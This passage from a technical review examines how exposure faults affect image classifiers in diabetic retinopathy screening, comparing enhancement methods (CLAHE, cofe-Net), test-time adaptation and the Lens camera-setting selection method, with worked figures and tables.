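Simulated captures would be cheaper than real ones. Kim and colleagues applied their converters, trained on ImageNet-ES, to the small photographs of CIFAR-100 without retraining them. Training a classifier on the converted images raised its accuracy on software-corrupted pictures from 35.2% to 36.7% but lowered it on normal ones from 51.2% to 50.8%. There was no camera test for CIFAR-100, so this result only weakly supports reusing converters on a new subject. Retinal images also differ from ImageNet pictures much more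 than CIFAR-100 images do.

Starting from a model with broader training helps more. Baek and colleagues tested three models of nearly the same size, about 90 million weights each, on auto-exposed photographs:

| Model | Training | Screen (%) | Prints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet | 60.0 | 30.8 |
| OpenCLIP-b | 2 billion captioned pictures | 66.1 | 38.8 |
| DINOv2-b | 142 million selected pictures | 74.5 | 44.5 |

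Size can't explain these differences, although the models' designs may explain some of them. The number of training pictures isn't decisive either, since DINOv2-b did best with far fewer than OpenCLIP-b. Size still matters, because DINOv2-g, which has twelve times as many weights as DINOv2-b and the same training pictures, scored 84.3% and 62.8%. The choice of pretraining is less clear for retinal images, since RETFound, as noted earlier, had a lower AUC than a network pretrained on everyday pictures.

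Adversarial training goes further than random brightening by looking for the exposure at which the network does worst and training on that one. For a limit of E stops, the program adjusts the weights to

minimise the average of [the largest L(x changed by e stops, y) for e between −E and E]

If exposure can vary by up to two stops in either direction, in half-stop steps, adversarial training tries nine versions of each photograph and trains the network on the one with the highest loss. If the network fails at only one of the nine exposures, adversarial training would use that exposure every time, whereas random brightening would use it one time in nine.

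The earlier results for shadows on road signs and for lightness curves suggest that training on the highest-loss edits would restore some accuracy, but neither experiment trained on plain exposure changes or used retinal images. This training is also more likely to produce false labels than training on random edits, because the highest-loss version of an image will often be the one in which the lesion has disappeared but the disease label remains. A network trained heavily on such images might refer too many healthy people.

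All these methods can fit the cameras in the training set too closely. To measure this, developers could train one version of a network on photographs from every camera and another on photographs from all but one, then test both on new photographs from the omitted camera. The test patients would be the same for both versions, so the difference in accuracy would show how much accuracy the network loses on an unfamiliar camera.

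### Correcting the stored image

Normalising each image by its own mean and spread can correct a uniform exposure error but not a shadow across one side. A common alternative is histogram equalisation, which spreads crowded pixel values over the full range:

new value = 255 × the share of pixels at or below the old value

*Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) notes that histogram equalisation helps with underexposed and overexposed photographs but may remove detail. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) refines the method by working on small tiles, so it can brighten a dark corner without brightening the rest of the image. It also limits how much it increases contrast.

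CLAHE limits the count at each brightness level because equalisation amplifies noise as well as lesions. If each of 25 neighbouring levels holds 4% of a tile's pixels, equalisation multiplies the differences between those levels by 255 × 0.04, or about ten. A lesion three levels darker than the retina becomes about 30 levels darker, and so does a speck of noise that was three levels darker. If CLAHE counts at most 1.2% of the pixels at any level, the multiplier is about three, and both become only about nine levels darker.

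*Luminosity-Adaptive Contrast Enhancement Using CLAHE for Retinal Fundus Images* (Mithra and Santhanam, 2026) combines CLAHE with a brightness correction. The method takes 0.14 seconds per photograph and needs no training data. Mithra and Santhanam call its accuracy at detecting disease suitable for clinical screening, but their evidence for this is weak because they tested it on three small public collections best known for work on tracing blood vessels.

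Other methods learn the correction. In *Modeling and Enhancing Low-Quality Retinal Fundus Images*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2020) added simulated lighting faults, blur and dust to 13,000 clean photographs, then trained a network, cofe-Net, to recover the originals from the degraded copies. They simulated the lighting faults with the formula that Ishihara and Matsumoto later adopted.

The main loss in cofe-Net's training is the squared difference between the corrected picture and the original, which gives little weight to small lesions. Erasing a microaneurysm of nine pixels, each 20 levels darker than the retina, adds 9 × 20² = 3,600 to the loss. Making a 512 × 512 photograph one level too bright everywhere adds 262,144, about 73 times as much, although no grader would notice the change. Because this loss alone gives over-smooth pictures, Shen and colleagues added one component that finds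 dust and another that traces the vessels and the optic disc, but none that marks lesions.

One study compared cofe-Net with nine other methods, including an earlier version of CLAHE for retinal photographs. In one test, a separate program traced the blood vessels in 100 degraded photographs. In another, ophthalmologists, other clinicians and students with experience of fundus images voted on corrected versions of real poor-quality photographs, giving 65 valid responses.

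| Correction | Vessel sensitivity (%) | Vessel AUC | Votes for image quality (%) | Votes for lesions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 0.924 | | |
| CLAHE | 59.1 | 0.957 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| cofe-Net | 60.0 | 0.957 | 40.5 | 39.8 |

The voters strongly preferred cofe-Net, but CLAHE helped the vessel-tracing program almost as much, which suggests that a correction's looks are a poor guide to its usefulness. cofe-Net also had an advantage in the vessel test, because the faults in its training images came from the same formulas as those in the test images. It had a clearer lead in outlining the optic disc and the cup at its centre, scoring 0.890 against 0.861 for CLAHE and 0.735 with no correction.

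Shen and colleagues didn't test whether retinopathy grading improved. Their only evidence on lesions is the votes and a few examples. The voters had no good photograph of the same eye for comparison, so they couldn't reliably tell a recovered lesion from an invented one.

### Can enhancement invent or erase lesions?

Where a fault has removed the evidence, a restoration network can only fill in what was typical of its training photographs. Suppose that a dark patch looks the same whether or not it hides a microaneurysm, and that 30% of such patches in the training set did hide one. If a microaneurysm has a pixel value of 100 and the surrounding retina 120, the output with the smallest average squared error is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 120 = 114. The network therefore draws the same faint spot for every patient with such a patch. The spot is only 6 darker than the retina, so the dark-spot filter from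 the earlier example, which needs a difference of more than 15, does not detect it.

Many newer enhancement methods train a network to produce realistic images. A faint grey spot looks unusual, so such a network would tend to draw either a full lesion or none, and either would be wrong for some patients. Enhancement can help only if the image file still contains the lesion in a form that the grading network can't use.

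Papers on newer methods describe similar problems. *SGW-GAN* (2026) reports that conventional enhancement blurred the boundaries between disease grades. Its own method is meant to keep mild and severe cases apart, and does so with slightly lower scores for similarity to the original photographs. *Multi-Scale Target-Aware Representation Learning for Fundus Image Enhancement* (2025) warns that single-scale methods can lose local detail, and that enhancement can be uneven and add artefacts. Promoting a new method is a reason to stress the faults of older ones, but the faults described in both papers are the ones that the arithmetic predicts.

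*Degradation-invariant Enhancement of Fundus Images via Pyramid Constraint Network* (2022) enhances photographs under constraints that preserve the structures of the retina. The review *Color Fundus Photography Analysis* (2026) describes a method designed to suppress noise while changing diseased areas as little as possible. It also describes one that learns, without a clear photograph of the same eye, to restore photographs taken through a cataract, which would make it easier to adapt to a new clinic. Much of this work still relies on simulated faults. *Bridging Synthetic and Real Images* (2023), for example, uses the faults simulated by Shen and colleagues, so a good score on those images may not carry over to photographs from a real misaligned camera.

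*EyeBench* (2025), a benchmark for enhancement methods, uses more relevant measures. Medical experts record how often a method changes a lesion or adds a false structure, and the benchmark also tests retinopathy grading. For lighting faults, the most convincing test would use patients whose first photograph was poor and whose second, taken after pupil-dilating eye drops, was good. Specialists would grade the second photograph, and the network would grade the first with and without enhancement. To pass, the enhancement method would have to raise the network's sensitivity without greatly reducing its specificity.

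A clinic that uses enhancement should run its quality gate on the original photograph. Otherwise a picture that no longer shows the lesions could pass because the software made it look clear.

### Adapting the network during use

Adaptation methods need no labels. They replace the stored mean and spread in batch normalisation layers with values from the photographs the network is currently grading. This helped Schneider and colleagues on ImageNet-C, but it was much less reliable on real photographs. Baek and colleagues tried three versions with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on auto-exposed photographs.

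| Method | Screen (%) | Prints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.2 | 13.1 |
| Statistics from the current batch | 30.7 | 15.8 |
| Stored statistics, updated continuously | 34.2 | 20.0 |
| Tent | 32.0 | 16.0 |

Tent also adjusts learned weights to make the network's answers more certain. It cannot check whether those answers are right, so it can reinforce mistakes. All three methods lowered accuracy on the screen and raised it on the prints, where even the best result left four out of five pictures misclassified. Baek and colleagues warn that such methods can fail when conditions change quickly.

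Adapting the layer to a batch of mixed exposures can leave lesions undetected and also create false alarms. In the earlier dark-spot filter example, the spread σ was 5 at normal exposure and 2.5 at half exposure, and the layer's output was z/σ − 3. If half the batch is normal and half is dark, the combined spread is about 3.95. A lesion with a response of 10 in a dark photograph then gives 10/3.95 − 3 = −0.5, so the network still misses it. Harmless texture with a response of 13 in a normal photograph gave 13/5 − 3 = −0.4 before adaptation, which counts as no signal, but now gives 13/3.95 − 3 = 0.3, a false signal that could cause a false alarm.

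In a clinic, the statistics would also depend on which patients came that day. A morning of elderly patients with cataracts could change the grade of a younger patient in the same batch. The network would also drift from the version its developers tested, making errors harder to trace.

### Taking a better photograph

Baek and colleagues' own remedy, Lens, leaves the network alone and changes the camera settings. It takes several photographs of the same scene, runs the network on each, and keeps the one with the highest confidence:

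chosen setting = the setting whose photograph has the largest maximum softmax score

Lens compares a network's confidence in its predictions at different camera settings and keeps the most confident one. In the paper's illustration, a network classifies a poorly exposed photo of a horse as a donkey with 68% confidence. At a better setting, it classifies the animal as a horse with 89% confidence, so Lens keeps the second prediction. The method needs no labels or training.

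When Lens could choose from all 27 settings, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 32.1% under auto-exposure to 78.6% on the screen, and from 17.6% to 43.3% on prints. Combining Lens with better training raised accuracy on prints further. With Lens, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, DeepAugment and more pictures went from 36.2% to 65.1%.

These gains are less impressive when compared with a good fixed setting, because auto-exposure was a very weak baseline in that dark room. On the screen, Lens scored lower than the best single setting for all eleven models with both figures. ResNet-50, for example, reached 80.1% at its best setting. On prints, Lens averaged 59.8% over twelve models, compared with 58.3% for the one fixed setting that suited both datasets. Lens does not need the correct labels, which Baek and colleagues needed to find those fixed settings. But a retinal camera always photographs the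 same kind of subject, so a clinic could calibrate it once on graded photographs and might then get much of the benefit from a single shot.

The number of photographs also matters. The next table shows ResNet-18 again.

| Method | Photographs | Time (s) | Screen (%) | Prints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting | 1 | | 54.1 | 32.5 |
| Lens, random settings | 6 | 0.53 | 73.4 | 26.9 |
| Lens, shortest shutter times | 18 | 0.16 | 73.7 | 25.1 |
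| Lens, all settings | 27 | 2.41 | 73.8 | 34.6 |
| Any of the settings correct | 27 | 2.41 | 87.9 | 52.6 |

On the screen, three random settings were enough to reach 68.7% accuracy, and using more than six added almost nothing. On prints, which reflect little light, the two faster versions were less accurate than the fixed setting. The version with the shortest shutter times starts with shots that are too dark, and after nine of them its accuracy was only 2.9%.

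The times are also too low, because they add up only the shutter times and leave out the time a camera takes to change its settings and store each picture. The team paused for a second between settings when it collected the photographs, and at that pace 18 photographs would take at least 17 seconds.

### Confident errors and repeated flashes

Lens fails when the network is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. ResNet-18 correctly classified 87.9% of pictures on the screen with at least one camera setting, but Lens chose a setting that gave the right answer for only 73.8%. On prints the gap was 18 percentage points. Some of the right answers that Lens missed were probably lucky guesses, since the network had 27 attempts at each picture, but Baek and colleagues also blame overconfidence. Detectors of unfamiliar pictures were no better at choosing the photograph. With ViM, one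 of these detectors, ResNet-18 scored 53.4% on the screen.

Confident errors could be more dangerous in screening than in these tests, because a retina looks healthy when poor exposure hides its lesions, whereas a blank picture doesn't look like an object such as a horse. Suppose a network gives referable disease a probability of 70% in a well-exposed photograph, but gives "healthy" 95% in a dark photograph of the same eye. Lens would keep the dark photograph because the network is more confident about it, and the patient would not be referred.

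A safer rule would discard photographs with too much clipping or darkness, then refer the patient if any remaining photograph showed disease. However, this would cause more false referrals. If each photograph of a healthy eye had a 10% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in three photographs would be 27% (1 − 0.9³). The actual figure would probably be lower, because errors tend to recur across photographs of the same eye.

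The pupil narrows after each flash, so the later photographs in a series taken without drops wouldn't have the exposures the software is designed for. If the second flash is one stop brighter but the pupil has shrunk from 4 mm to 3 mm, which reduces the light by 0.8 of a stop, the second photograph is at most 0.2 of a stop brighter than the first. Waiting for the pupil to recover makes each visit longer, and drops have the drawbacks described earlier. Six flashes per eye, let alone 27, would be hard to justify for a routine check.

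One flash might be enough if the camera kept its raw file. Software could make darker, normal and brighter versions from that file and give all three to the network. This could recover highlights that the camera's own processing would have clipped and faint shadows that 8-bit rounding would have merged. It couldn't remove noise or restore detail that had clipped on the sensor, so the camera would need to underexpose slightly to protect the pale lesions. Baek and colleagues tested Lens with one model of camera on pictures of everyday objects, so both the raw-file version and the original method would need a trial on patients before a clinic relied on them.
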